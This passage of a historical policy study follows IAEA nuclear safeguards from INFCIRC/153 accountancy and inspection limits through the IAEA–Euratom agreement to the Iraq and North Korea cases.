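Uranium exporters also got an exemption from inspection for ore and uranium concentrate, the powder that mills produce from ore. Governments only have to tell the agency about imports and about exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, and they don't have to report either if the uranium is for a non-nuclear use.

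### From the first declaration to the monthly accounts

A country must send the agency an initial report listing all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement comes into force. Full safeguards start when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. The agency uses the report to create a single inventory, regardless of where the material came from, and inspectors visit to verify it. On these *ad hoc* inspections, they may go anywhere that the report or related inspections indicate there is nuclear material, and are not yet limited to strategic points.

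The government describes the design of each plant, and inspectors may check the description on site. The government and the IAEA use these descriptions to write the Subsidiary Arrangements, a detailed supplement to the agreement that lists the strategic points and the records each plant must keep. The supplement is supposed to take effect within 90 days of the agreement.

The government then has to run a national accounting system divided into *material balance areas*. Each is part of a plant, or sometimes a whole plant, where operators can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. A reprocessing plant might have one for the used fuel, one for the chemical process and one for the plutonium store. If a step is commercially sensitive, the government can ask for a separate area around it, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without seeing the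 step itself.

Operators record every change in the stock of nuclear material in each area and keep the records for at least five years. The government must report these changes to the agency within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, so a shipment on 1 March might not be reported until 30 April. Operators also periodically take a physical inventory, and the government must report the results within 30 days. It must report without delay if it thinks that an unusual amount may be missing, or that an unexpected change to a seal or barrier could have allowed someone to remove material.

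On routine inspections, the agency's staff compare these reports with the plant's records, and the records with the material. They can count fuel assemblies, take samples, check the instruments and make their own measurements. They can also install cameras and seals if the Subsidiary Arrangements allow them. If the seal on a plutonium store is intact, the inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement instead of measuring the plutonium again.

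### Material unaccounted for

INFCIRC/153 calls material accountancy a measure of "fundamental importance", with seals and cameras as supplements. The key figure for each area is the material unaccounted for, or MUF, the gap between the books and the measured stock:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium. It receives 1,000 kg in used fuel, ships 960 kg and finds 230 kg in stock at the end of the year. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 200 + 1,000 − 960 − 230, or 10 kg. That is more than a significant quantity (8 kg), so someone may have taken enough plutonium for a bomb. But if the plant can measure incoming plutonium only to within 1 per cent, the figure for receipts alone could be wrong by 10 kg, and it is possible that no plutonium is missing.

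A MUF of zero would not prove that no material had been removed, either. If the instruments had understated the receipts by 10 kg, someone could have removed 10 kg and the books would still balance.

Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a MUF justifies an investigation. For simplicity, the figures here assume that only the receipts figure is uncertain and that the 1 per cent is one standard deviation. If inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of 20, they should investigate any MUF above about 16 kg. A diversion of 8 kg would then trigger an investigation only about one time in five. For inspectors to catch it 95 per cent of the time with the same false-alarm rate, the plant would have to measure its receipts to within about 0.24 per cent.

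Taking stock every month would make a sudden theft easier to spot, because only about 83 kg would arrive between stocktakings and a 1 per cent measurement error would be less than 1 kg. It would help much less against someone who took 700 g a month, which adds up to more than 8 kg in a year. If a badly calibrated instrument made the same 1 per cent error each month, the total would still reach 10 kg over a year. Operators also dislike frequent stocktaking because they usually have to stop the plant and clean out the pipes.

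Better instruments help only up to a certain plant size. The problem hardly arises at an ordinary power reactor, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies.

INFCIRC/153 acknowledges this uncertainty. It requires the agency's technical conclusion to be a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each area, with the limits of accuracy. Someone then has to judge whether the amount is worrying. The system's stated aim is the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities, but the text does not define "timely" or specify how much is significant.

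### How much inspection a country has to accept

INFCIRC/66 limited the number of visits, while INFCIRC/153 mostly limits the time inspectors can spend. That time is counted in inspector-days of up to eight hours, and 300 inspector-days make an inspector-year. The limits depend on the type of plant and on E, which is the plant's stock of nuclear material or the amount that leaves it in a year at normal capacity, whichever is larger, measured in effective kilograms.

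| Plant | Maximum routine inspection a year | If E = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Any plant with E up to 5 | One inspection | – |
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 inspector-days | 50 |
| Other plant with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E inspector-days, but never less than 450 | 600 |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E inspector-days | 260 |

A plant that produces 400 kg of plutonium a year has an E of 400. Its limit is 30 × √400, or 600 inspector-days a year, so the agency could keep two inspectors there for 300 days each. A plant making reactor fuel from uranium enriched to 3 per cent would have to handle about 444 tonnes a year to reach the same E, and would get less than half as much inspection. This seems reasonable for low-enriched uranium.

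The minimum of 450 inspector-days allows the agency much more inspection at small plants than the formula alone would. For a plutonium laboratory with an E of 8, or one significant quantity, the formula gives only 85 inspector-days, but 450 is enough to have an inspector there every day of the year.

Because of the square root, a plant with four times as much plutonium gets only twice as much inspection. If the measurement error stays at 1 per cent, it becomes four times as large in kilograms. The agency therefore has the least inspection time per kilogram at large plants, where a missing bomb's worth of plutonium is hardest to detect from the accounts.

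The limits mattered little in practice. Fischer, citing the American negotiator Myron Kratzer, says they were far above the agency's actual inspection effort. Britain, which was about to join the European Community and often sided with Euratom's members, may have proposed them. They probably served to reassure governments that did not know how many inspectors to expect. A separate rule, which requires the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, may have restricted inspection more.

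The agency must give 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere. It can also make some routine inspections, chosen at random, without notice. It must consider the plant's operating schedule and, where practicable, tell the government the general periods when it expects to make these visits, so they are not always a complete surprise.

### Special inspections and the Board's finding

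If routine inspections leave a question unanswered, the agency can ask for a *special inspection*. It may do so if it wants to check a government's report of an unusual loss, or if it considers the information it has, including the government's explanations, "not adequate" for it to do its job. A special inspection may take more time than the routine limits allow. It may also give inspectors access to other information or places, including locations that are not strategic points.

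However, the agency must consult the government at once and get its agreement for the extra access. If they disagree, either side can take the dispute to arbitration. But if the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent" to verify that nobody has diverted material, it can tell the government to allow it without delay, even during arbitration.

If the government still refuses, the Board can make the reports and use the penalties that the Statute provides for once it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The agency does not have to prove that the government is making a bomb. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance the safeguards have already provided and give the government every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The government cannot take the Board's finding to arbitration.

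This is a sensible standard of proof, because only the government can give inspectors access, and it would otherwise benefit from refusing. The standard also applies to a large MUF that nobody can explain. But the Board would be reluctant to accuse a government whose plant might merely have poor instruments, and the government could spend months offering explanations.

### Wider coverage, narrower access

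Fischer describes the inspection procedures in INFCIRC/153 as somewhat less constraining than the old ones, but access inside plants as even more restricted.

| | INFCIRC/66 | INFCIRC/153 |
|---|---|---|
| What is under safeguards | Plants, equipment and material under a particular agreement, and material that comes from them | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities |
| Forbidden use | Any military purpose | Nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives |
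| Limit on routine inspection | Number of visits, with access at all times to the largest reactors and many other plants | Inspector-days |
| Routine access inside a plant | The plant, its material, instruments and records | Strategic points and records |
| Duration | Can end when the agreement expires | As long as the country belongs to the NPT |

Under INFCIRC/66, the country with two identical reactors on the same site, only one of them safeguarded, could legally make plutonium for a bomb in the other. Under INFCIRC/153, it has to declare the uranium in both, and inspectors visit both. But the agency can spend at most 50 inspector-days a year on each reactor, whereas the old rules gave it access at all times to a reactor that scored above 60 effective kilograms.

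The wider coverage is still worth more than the access inspectors lost, because a government can no longer legally make plutonium for a bomb in a plant next to the inspected one.

One gap in the new system is that a country can take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty allows, such as submarine fuel. It has to tell the agency how much material is involved and promise not to make explosives with it, but the agency has no right to see how the navy uses it. As of 1997, no country had used this procedure. The agency's staff had closed a larger loophole by making clear that enrichment and reprocessing do not in themselves count as military activities, so a navy cannot have its own uninspected plants for making highly enriched uranium.

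The agreement also lasts only as long as the country stays in the NPT. A country can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Any INFCIRC/66 agreements that this agreement had suspended would then apply again, but only to the plants and material they had covered before.

### Material that nobody declared

The most serious dispute about INFCIRC/153 is whether it allowed the agency to look for nuclear material that a government had failed to declare.

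The case that the model agreement let the agency look for undeclared material starts with the second paragraph, which gives the agency the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards are applied to all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, not just to the material on the government's list. Fischer reports that the committee agreed on this, so hiding material would breach the agreement even if all the declared material was accounted for. The agreement also allows special inspections when the agency's information is "not adequate". If the agency suspects that a government is hiding something, its information is clearly not adequate, so it can ask to go to places that the government never mentioned. Fischer argues in his history that the agreements set no limit on where inspectors can go on a special inspection.

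The case against is based on how the rest of the system works. Inspectors start from the government's own report, visit strategic points in plants that the government has described, and calculate the MUF for each area. None of these steps can reveal a secret plant that uses secret uranium, because that uranium never entered the accounts. The stated objective is to detect diversion *from* peaceful activities, and a purely military plant with its own supply was never part of them. Governments that had insisted on limiting inspectors to strategic points and a minimum of information are unlikely to have thought they were also agreeing to a search of the whole country.

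In a later essay, Fischer instead emphasized two limits that "proved crucial". He wrote that safeguards would apply only to material in plants that the government had declared, and that inspectors would normally see only strategic points in those plants.

The two accounts are compatible if one describes the agency's legal powers and the other its normal work. The argument that the agency had a legal right to search is stronger. The committee would have had little reason to give the agency a duty covering all nuclear material, and a procedure for visiting additional locations, if a government could escape both by leaving a plant off its list. The right was weak, however, because the agency had to ask the government first and, if the government refused, persuade the Board.

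The agency also needed a reason to ask for a special inspection. It had no intelligence service, and before 1991 governments were reluctant to share what their satellites and spies had found, since this could reveal their sources. A government could spend years building a reactor without telling the agency, because it had to describe a new plant only "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrived. For 20 years the agency never used a special inspection to visit an undeclared location, and it began to reconsider only after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991.

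## Euratom's own inspectors and the 1973 agreement

The 1971 model agreement assumed that each government would keep its own nuclear accounts and that the agency would check them. This did not suit Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, because they belonged to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which already kept accounts for all of them and sent its own inspectors into their plants.

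### Checking what the user declared

The five countries and France signed the Euratom treaty in Rome in March 1957, and it came into force on 1 January 1958. Under the treaty, the Community owns the plutonium and enriched uranium that its members use for civilian purposes. Companies and governments still run the plants, and they can use the material as they like as long as they obey the safeguards rules. Community ownership therefore changes much less than the international ownership that Acheson's consultants proposed in 1946.

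Operators have to describe their plants to Euratom's executive commission (since 1967 the European Commission), keep records and admit its inspectors. The commission can punish a company directly and, in a serious case, take away its nuclear material. The IAEA has to deal with governments and cannot seize anything. In *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)* (2015), Kilb, a Euratom official, attributes the commission's "extraordinary legal powers" to the supranational character of European integration.

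Euratom's inspectors also check a different promise, that nobody has diverted material from its "intended and declared use", whether or not the new use is military. A laboratory that declares enriched uranium for a research reactor and then sells it to a power company has broken the rule, although both uses are peaceful. A government may still openly set plutonium aside for bombs, and Euratom does not inspect material in military use. France was working on a bomb in 1957 and was unlikely to sign a treaty that forbade one.

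### Washington accepts Euratom's inspectors

In 1958 the United States and Euratom planned to build nuclear power stations with a total output of 1,000 megawatts of electricity by the end of 1963. Elsewhere the United States inspected what it supplied, but here it agreed to rely on Euratom to do so. Euratom promised to set up a safeguards system and to keep everything it received, and any plutonium made with it, in peaceful use. The United States could check only that the system was working.

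Sterling Cole, the agency's Director General, protested to Lewis Strauss at the US Atomic Energy Commission on 12 May and appealed to Eisenhower within a week. Robert McKinney, the American member of the agency's Board, telegraphed Christian Herter at the State Department that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Strauss took their side at a meeting in Washington on 6 June. They objected that Euratom would be inspecting itself, and that other regions might set up their own atomic organisations to keep international inspectors out; Cole warned of a "Latinatom". Bernard Baruch read about the dispute in the *New York Times* and wrote to Eisenhower for reassurance.

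The term "self-inspection" was only partly fair. Italian or Belgian officials might inspect a West German plant, so neither the company nor its government would be checking itself. The system would fail only if several members wanted it to. Cole's supporters could not assume that they would, but it was conceivable if Timerbaev was right about the secret bomb agreement between West Germany and France.

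John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, told Strauss in a letter of 23 May that Cole's protest did not change his views. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1958–1960, Western European Integration and Security* quotes the letter in a source note. Dulles and Eisenhower put European integration first. Fischer explains that they hoped nuclear power would make Western Europe less dependent on imported oil, and that common institutions would tie a democratic West Germany to its neighbours and end its old enmity with France.

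Fischer adds that Euratom was already applying a comprehensive safeguards system, while the agency had none. That can hardly have been true in June 1958, when Euratom was less than six months old and was only promising to set one up. The argument was better by June 1960, when *Briefing Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, written for a congressional hearing, described Euratom's multinational inspections as already operating. The agency's Board had still not given final approval to its first rules.

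In the same briefing, the officials conceded that the alternative, American safeguards, had "very little validity in fact", because the United States was unable or unwilling to police them properly. They were defending their choice of Euratom, so they had a reason to make their own inspections look weak. But their admission fits Paul Jolles's memory of friendly and easy-going American inspectors.

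Cole won some changes to the wording. Myron Kratzer recalls in *IAEA Safeguards* that the two sides added "hortatory language" to reduce the conflict. Euratom would consult the agency to make the two systems "reasonably compatible", and would discuss with the Americans from time to time whether the agency might help. Neither clause obliged Euratom to admit agency inspectors. The United States and Euratom signed the full agreement on 8 November 1958.

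### Twenty years outside Western Europe

According to Fischer, the agreement kept the agency's inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. This mattered little at first, because by mid-1960 the joint programme had produced only one firm project, a power station in Italy, and the agency could not have inspected a reactor of that size anyway. The exclusion became serious after 1964, when the agency had rules for large reactors and the United States was pressing its other customers to accept agency inspectors.

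Fischer considers the political damage worse. He argues that the Soviet Union lost its reason to help build up the inspection system once it could no longer hope that the agency would watch West Germany. This is plausible but explains only part of Soviet policy. The Soviet Union already opposed safeguards before the 1958 agreement, and although the agreement may have prolonged that opposition, the Soviet Union still began supporting safeguards in 1963.

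The "Latinatom" did not appear for more than 30 years, until Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspectorate in 1991, and even then they accepted agency inspection alongside it. But Cole and Strauss were right that other countries would want whatever Euratom had been given. Japan, a single country rather than a regional group, was the first to ask.

### The Euratom countries' conditions

At Soviet insistence, the NPT did not let Euratom's safeguards replace the agency's. But the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons could negotiate with the agency as a group. When they signed the treaty in 1969, they said they would not ratify it without a satisfactory agreement with the agency, one that left the Community's rights and obligations unchanged.

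Keeping Euratom's inspectors mattered more because of France, which had not signed the NPT and, as a nuclear-weapon state, would not have had to accept agency inspection even if it had. If the agency had replaced Euratom in the other five countries, the Community would have had one inspectorate for France and another for everyone else. Having Euratom inspect all six preserved a single system, although only the five would also have agency inspectors.

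Talks began in November 1971. The Euratom governments had apparently told their negotiators to propose that Euratom apply the safeguards required by the NPT, while the agency only spot-checked Euratom's work. The agency's team did not know about these instructions and rejected the idea, which had no basis in the treaty. After seven rounds, the two sides agreed on a text in July 1972, under which each would apply its own safeguards.

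The agreement was signed in Brussels on 5 April 1973. Denmark and Ireland had recently joined the Community, and it would replace the agreements they had already made with the agency. Sigvard Eklund, who had succeeded Cole as Director General, said it would bring more than half the nuclear power plants in countries without nuclear weapons under NPT safeguards.

The 1973 agreement came into force on 21 February 1977, almost four years after it was signed. The original five had ratified the NPT on 2 May 1975, but some still had to change their laws before agency inspectors could enter their plants. Even counting from ratification, the five missed the NPT's 18-month deadline by more than three months. The agency and Euratom did not settle the last important arrangements for individual plants until March 1979.

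### Two inspectorates in one plant

The agency published the agreement as INFCIRC/193, *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany...* (1973). Most of it follows the 1971 model, with Euratom in place of a national government. A protocol of 25 articles divides the work between Euratom and the agency.

| Task | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Collects operators' reports, checks them and keeps central accounts | Receives monthly reports of changes in stock, and the results of stocktaking |
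| Plant design | Collects the information and examines it with the agency | Examines it with Euratom and can check it on site |
| Routine inspection | Spends more inspector-days than the agency at every plant | Attends some of Euratom's inspections |
| Samples | Takes samples from randomly chosen batches | Normally takes its own from the same batches, at the same time |
| Inspection records | Sends its working papers from shared inspections and its reports on the others | Reviews them |

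At a shared inspection, the agency's inspector watches Euratom's inspector do the work whenever that is enough for the agency's purposes. He can do a task himself if the agency and Euratom listed it in advance in the detailed arrangements for the plant. He can also step in if he finds during the visit that this is "essential and urgent", but only if nobody could have foreseen the need and the agency could not otherwise do its job.

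Watching a Euratom inspector weigh a container gives the agency good evidence that the weighing took place, but weaker evidence that the scales were accurate or that the contents matched the label. The protocol therefore requires the two bodies to agree on how to check measurement standards and choose random samples. The agency also keeps its general right to make independent measurements.

For each plant, the two bodies calculate in advance how many days each will spend there. In normal conditions the agency may not exceed its number of days, but this limit applies only while Euratom sends its reports and carries out its share of the inspections. The condition is sensible, since the agency can do less only because Euratom is doing more. If the agency thinks Euratom has fallen short, a joint committee has to meet as soon as possible.

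*IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, an explanation Fischer wrote while working for the agency, describes the agency as adding a "thin" layer of sampling to Euratom's "fatter" one. Suppose Euratom takes samples from 100 containers, and the agency takes duplicates from 20 and measures them itself. If someone has falsified ten of Euratom's results, the agency has about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of those ten containers. If only one result is false, the chance is 20 per cent.

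A thin layer of agency checks is therefore likely to expose widespread falsification but likely to miss a single false result, which matters if one container holds several kilograms of plutonium. The checks also work only if nobody can predict which containers the agency will choose.

The two bodies later decided that watching was not enough at some of the most sensitive plants, such as those that make plutonium fuel, so they formed joint teams there. Inspectors from both sides divided the measurements between them and used each other's results. The European Commission (1979) listed the joint teams among the "delicate compromises" that had made the agreement workable after long and difficult talks. By then the original rules for calculating inspection effort were out of date, but the Commission feared that changing them might reopen the whole agreement.

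France remained a gap in the system. The agency can normally inspect nuclear material before it leaves the countries covered by the agreement, but not if the material is going elsewhere in the Community. A West German company could therefore send used fuel to France for reprocessing without an agency inspection before it left. Euratom had to notify the agency of the transfer and continued to track the fuel in France, but INFCIRC/193 gave the agency no right to follow it there.

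### Japan asks for the same terms

Japan did not intend to ratify the NPT on worse terms than West Germany, its industrial competitor. Japanese officials had hinted several times that they wanted an agreement almost identical to Euratom's, and they largely got one. Japan's protocol, however, would apply only if Japan built a national inspection system as technically effective and independent as Euratom's. The government took this as a promise of equal treatment, which allowed the Japanese parliament to approve the NPT. Japan ratified the treaty on 8 June 1976, and its safeguards agreement came into force on 2 December 1977.

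The talks with Japan also led the agency to create a permanent group of safeguards advisers in 1975. Its members officially served as individuals, but Fischer says their advice reflected the policies of the countries most affected by inspection.

Officially, Euratom and Japan received special terms for purely technical and organisational reasons. Fischer gave this kind of reason in 1973, stressing the experience of Euratom's inspectors. In his later history, he called the official explanation a "convenient fiction" and said the agency had needed the special terms to get West Germany and Japan into the treaty.

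The technical argument was much weaker when applied to Japan. Euratom's inspectors were independent of the companies they inspected and, to a large extent, of any one government. Japan could make its inspectors independent of the electricity companies, but they would still work for the Japanese government. If that government decided to divert plutonium, its inspectors could not offer the protection that a multinational staff might.

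### Delay and acceptance

The American decision of 1958 delayed international inspection in Western Europe, but by less than the 20 years that agency inspectors were absent from the region. The agency could not have inspected large reactors there before 1964, and its rules for other plants came later. Without the exemption, the United States could probably have handed inspection of American-supplied reactors in West Germany and Italy to the agency in the mid-1960s, as it did in Japan. That would have brought inspectors in about ten years earlier, though only to particular plants and fuel.

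By 1971 the agency had little choice but to work with Euratom, because the five countries would not otherwise ratify the NPT. This suggests that the 1973 agreement made inspection acceptable to them. But the agency was in this position partly because American support in 1958 had helped Euratom establish an inspectorate, which its members would not give up 13 years later.

It is less clear that the arrangement made inspection affordable. The agency needed fewer inspector-days because Euratom's staff did most of the work, so countries outside Europe paid less. But the Europeans were paying for a second inspectorate, and at shared inspections one inspector often watched another work. The total cost was almost certainly higher than if one competent body had done the job alone.

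### The partnership since 1992

In April 1992 the agency and Euratom agreed on a "New Partnership Approach" to reduce this duplication. The agency had just discovered how much it had missed in Iraq, so it had good reason to want to free inspectors from work at well-run European plants. Under the new approach, one inspector could do a job for both bodies if a second was not needed, and the two bodies began to share more equipment, laboratory work and training. Each still reaches its own conclusions.

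INFCIRC/193 now covers all the European Union countries without nuclear weapons. Since 2004 the agency has also had wider rights to information and access in these countries under the Additional Protocol, which is designed to help it look for undeclared activities. Euratom supplies much of the information about nuclear material, while governments generally report on activities outside Euratom's authority, such as the manufacture of enrichment equipment.

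In France, Euratom inspects civilian nuclear material, and the agency inspects only what it selects under a voluntary agreement. Britain had a similar arrangement until it left the European Union and Euratom in 2020. Its nuclear regulator had to build its own safeguards inspectorate, which took over from Euratom at the end of that year.

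## How inspection grew, why it was slow and what it missed

The agency was almost 20 years old when the Euratom agreement came into force in February 1977. The table gives the time to each step from the first atomic explosion, on 16 July 1945, and from Eisenhower's speech of 8 December 1953.

| Step | Date | Years since the first bomb | Years since the speech | What had changed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
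| Statute in force | July 1957 | 12.0 | 3.6 | The Soviet Union had joined the talks, and members did not have to accept inspectors |
| First rules, for small reactors | January 1961 | 15.5 | 7.1 | Canada's uranium for Japan had forced the Board to discuss inspection |
| Rules for reactors of any size | February 1964 | 18.6 | 10.2 | The Soviet Union and India had stopped objecting, and Japan and India wanted large reactors |
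| Rules for almost every kind of plant | June 1968 | 22.9 | 14.5 | The Soviet Union supported safeguards, and the agency had tried out inspection at a reprocessing plant |
| Model agreement for the NPT | March 1971 | 25.6 | 17.3 | The superpowers had agreed on the treaty, and West Germany and Japan had won limits on access |
| Euratom agreement in force | February 1977 | 31.6 | 23.2 | Euratom had kept its own inspectors |
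| Additional Protocol approved | May 1997 | 51.8 | 43.4 | Inspectors had found Iraq's secret programme |

### From 11 states to 96

The agency's early growth was fast, but it began from almost nothing. Fischer gives figures for the mid-1960s and for 1970.

| | Mid-1960s | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| States with safeguards agreements | 11 (June 1964) | 32 (June) |
| Plants covered | 36 reactors (June 1964) | 82, including 10 power reactors (June) |
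| Safeguards budget | $354,000 (1965) | $1,272,000 |
| Agency's regular budget | $7,938,000 (1965) | $12,250,000 |
| Safeguards as a share of the regular budget | 4.5% | 10.4% |

The safeguards budget more than tripled in five years, while the regular budget grew by about half. But $1.27 million for 82 plants is only about $15,500 per plant. The agency had about $4.2 million for technical assistance in 1970, so it still spent far more on promoting nuclear technology than on inspecting it. It held its first training course for inspectors in 1969, ten years after the Board approved safeguards for the Japanese reactor.

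After 1970 most of the growth came from the NPT. Fischer reported in 1987 that the agency had safeguards agreements with 96 states. Its laboratory work also expanded. The agency and the national laboratories working with it analysed about 480 samples of nuclear material in 1975, and in the 1980s the agency's own laboratory analysed more than 1,000 a year.

The number of agreements is a poor guide to how much the agency inspected, because many countries had no nuclear facilities. At the end of 1996, 63 members of the NPT had not concluded the safeguards agreement that the treaty requires. More than 50 of them had missed the deadline, some by 20 years or more, but only five of those had any material or facilities that needed inspection.

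### What held inspection back

Distrust between the superpowers fits the timing of inspection's growth in the 1960s well. After the Soviet Union changed its position in 1963, the Board took about five years to extend its rules from small reactors to almost the whole fuel cycle. Before that, Soviet opposition slowed the Board but could not stop it, since the Western majority won the votes in 1959 and 1961. But distrust cannot explain the six years between the model agreement and the start of agency inspection in the Euratom countries, because by then both superpowers wanted strict inspection there.

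The best explanation for how little the agency inspected in its first years is that there were few civilian nuclear plants. In Fischer's account, the industry's turning point was Oyster Creek, an American power station he calls the first truly cost-competitive nuclear plant. Orders surged in the United States, then in Western Europe and Japan. Construction began on the American reactors at Tarapur in India in October 1964, and on a Canadian one in Rajasthan in August 1965. The Board had agreed in February 1963 to extend the inspection rules to large reactors, so in India the rules were ready before the plants. But Western Europe already had civilian plants that agency inspectors could not enter, and the largest nuclear plants were making material for American and Soviet weapons.

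Competition among suppliers took business from the agency from the start, and it continued after the United States began handing its inspections over to the agency. In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany agreed to sell Brazil eight power reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Under American pressure, South Korea cancelled its contract and France cancelled Pakistan's, but Pakistan already had the blueprints. West Germany went ahead with its sale to Brazil.

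All three sales required agency safeguards, and for the first time the agreements covered technology as well as plants and material. If Brazil built another plant using essentially the same process within 20 years, it had to tell the agency and accept inspection there. Fischer notes that this rule relied largely on the buyer's honesty. Engineers could also learn to handle uranium gas in an inspected plant and then use the skill in a secret one. This reportedly happened in Brazil before it gave up its plans for a bomb.

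Immature measurement techniques delayed inspection much less at reactors than at plants that process plutonium. Inspectors could have counted the fuel rods in a small research reactor in 1957, but in the late 1960s several countries were still experimenting with ways to measure plutonium in solution. This helps explain why the agency had rules for reactors before it had any for reprocessing plants, but not why the agency took more than three years to agree on rules for small reactors.

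Resistance to foreign inspectors lasted longest, because governments usually accepted wider inspection only in return for limits on what inspectors could do. These limits included the 1961 requirement of a week's notice and the 1971 restriction to strategic points. After 1971 the agency also had to state, in the detailed arrangements for each plant, how many days its inspectors would normally spend there.

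Governments could also reject individual inspectors, and some used this right to keep out whole groups, such as nationals of countries outside the NPT or people who did not speak Spanish. Some NATO members would not accept inspectors from communist countries.

The delays came mainly from Soviet opposition and the shortage of plants before 1963, and from resistance to inspectors and the dispute over Euratom after 1968. Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when things were going well and gave it more to do after something had gone badly wrong.

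### What routine inspection found

For its first three decades the agency never found a country in breach of a safeguards agreement. It came closest in September 1981, when the Director General told the Board that he could not verify that nobody was diverting fuel from two reactors, one in India and the other, Kanupp, in Pakistan. Kanupp originally ran on Canadian fuel, so inspectors knew how much was arriving. Once Pakistan could make its own fuel, they could no longer be sure how much uranium went through the reactor. Pakistan at first refused extra safeguards because its agreement did not mention them, but both countries later accepted them.

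Iraq had already caused a more public dispute. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Tamuz 1, a 40-megawatt research reactor that France had built at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The reactor had not yet started up. Israel said Iraq had planned to make plutonium by surrounding the core with natural uranium between inspections, then removing the uranium before the inspectors came back.

Hans Gruemm, the agency's head of safeguards, replied that inspectors would have seen the equipment and that automatic cameras would have recorded the uranium being moved. Israel had assumed two inspections a year, but the agency intended to inspect every two weeks once France had delivered all the fuel. Fischer thinks inspectors would have caught any attempt to make a significant quantity of plutonium, partly because French engineers were going to work at the reactor for several years. He adds that, with hindsight,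 Iraq obviously planned to make a bomb. He also questions whether it was wise to sell such a powerful reactor to a country with almost no civilian use for it, though the agency's staff had no authority to raise that question.

### Iraq's second programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. In the 1980s the agency's inspectors came to the Tuwaitha nuclear centre twice a year to check two small reactors and their fuel. The centre had more than 80 other buildings, many behind a high earth bank. Some of these buildings housed important parts of a weapons programme, but the inspectors had no routine right to enter them because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material there.

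Iraq's programme seems to have begun in 1981. It tried to enrich uranium by chemical exchange, in gas centrifuges, and by electromagnetic separation, in which a magnetic field bends the path of uranium-235 slightly more than that of the heavier uranium-238. The United States had used the electromagnetic method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient. When an Iraqi defector described it in early 1991, his claim seemed incredible.

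Iraq used none of its declared nuclear material in these projects, so the routine inspections did what the 1971 system required and still missed a programme that employed thousands of people. By French and other estimates, the programme would have cost more than $10 billion in an industrialised country.

Inspection of declared fuel also had a weakness, because the agency set the inspection schedule for each reactor separately. Iraq had more than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, about the "significant quantity" needed for a bomb, but it was split between two reactors and neither held enough alone. Documents that Iraq released in 1995 showed that during the 1991 Gulf War it had planned to seize all this fuel just after an inspection and make a single weapon. It would have had almost six months before the next visit. Fischer considers the plan implausible for several reasons, but the agency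 could easily have guarded against it by counting all the fuel together, which would have meant at least four inspections a year.

The agency discovered the programme only because Iraq had lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons work and asked the agency to find and eliminate it. The inspectors could now go anywhere without warning and take away documents. In June Iraqi officials kept them out of one site, but the inspectors saw workers loading parts of electromagnetic separators onto lorries. In September Iraqi officials held inspectors in a car park for four days after the inspectors refused to give up documents they had seized.

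By September 1994 the agency had spent more than 2,500 inspector-days in Iraq, or roughly 750 a year, and had visited 151 sites. The 1971 model allows at most 100 inspector-days a year for routine inspection of two reactors. But longer visits to the same reactors would not have revealed the programme. The inspectors needed access to other buildings and a reason to search them, and the United States told them where to look.

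Estimates differed on how close Iraq had come to a bomb. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN commission on Iraq's other weapons, estimated in 1991 that Iraq could have had enough material within 12 to 18 months. In April 1992, weapons designers from four nuclear powers examined the captured documents and reportedly concluded that Iraq had been at least three years away from a bomb. The two estimates do not necessarily conflict, because getting the material is only one step in building a bomb. By either estimate, without the war Iraq might have had a bomb before the agency knew anything about it.

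### North Korea's plutonium

The agency did much better in North Korea. The country joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, almost five years late. In May 1992 it declared a reprocessing plant and less than 100 grams of plutonium. It said it had separated all the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors took samples to check North Korea's account. Plutonium slowly produces americium, another radioactive element, as one of its isotopes decays. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount present afterward shows roughly how long ago the plutonium was separated. The agency's analyses indicated several rounds of reprocessing, not one, and the waste North Korea provided did not match its plutonium. The agency therefore concluded that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted,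 though it could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

Waste from the earlier operations could have settled the question. American satellite images showed two buildings of the kind used to store such waste. North Korea had camouflaged them and left them out of its declaration. It said they were military sites and refused to let inspectors in. Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, then demanded a special inspection, the first of an undeclared location, and the Board endorsed his request on 25 February 1993.

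North Korea replied on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The Council only "invited" North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. But in May 1994 the operators unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed most of the evidence of its history.

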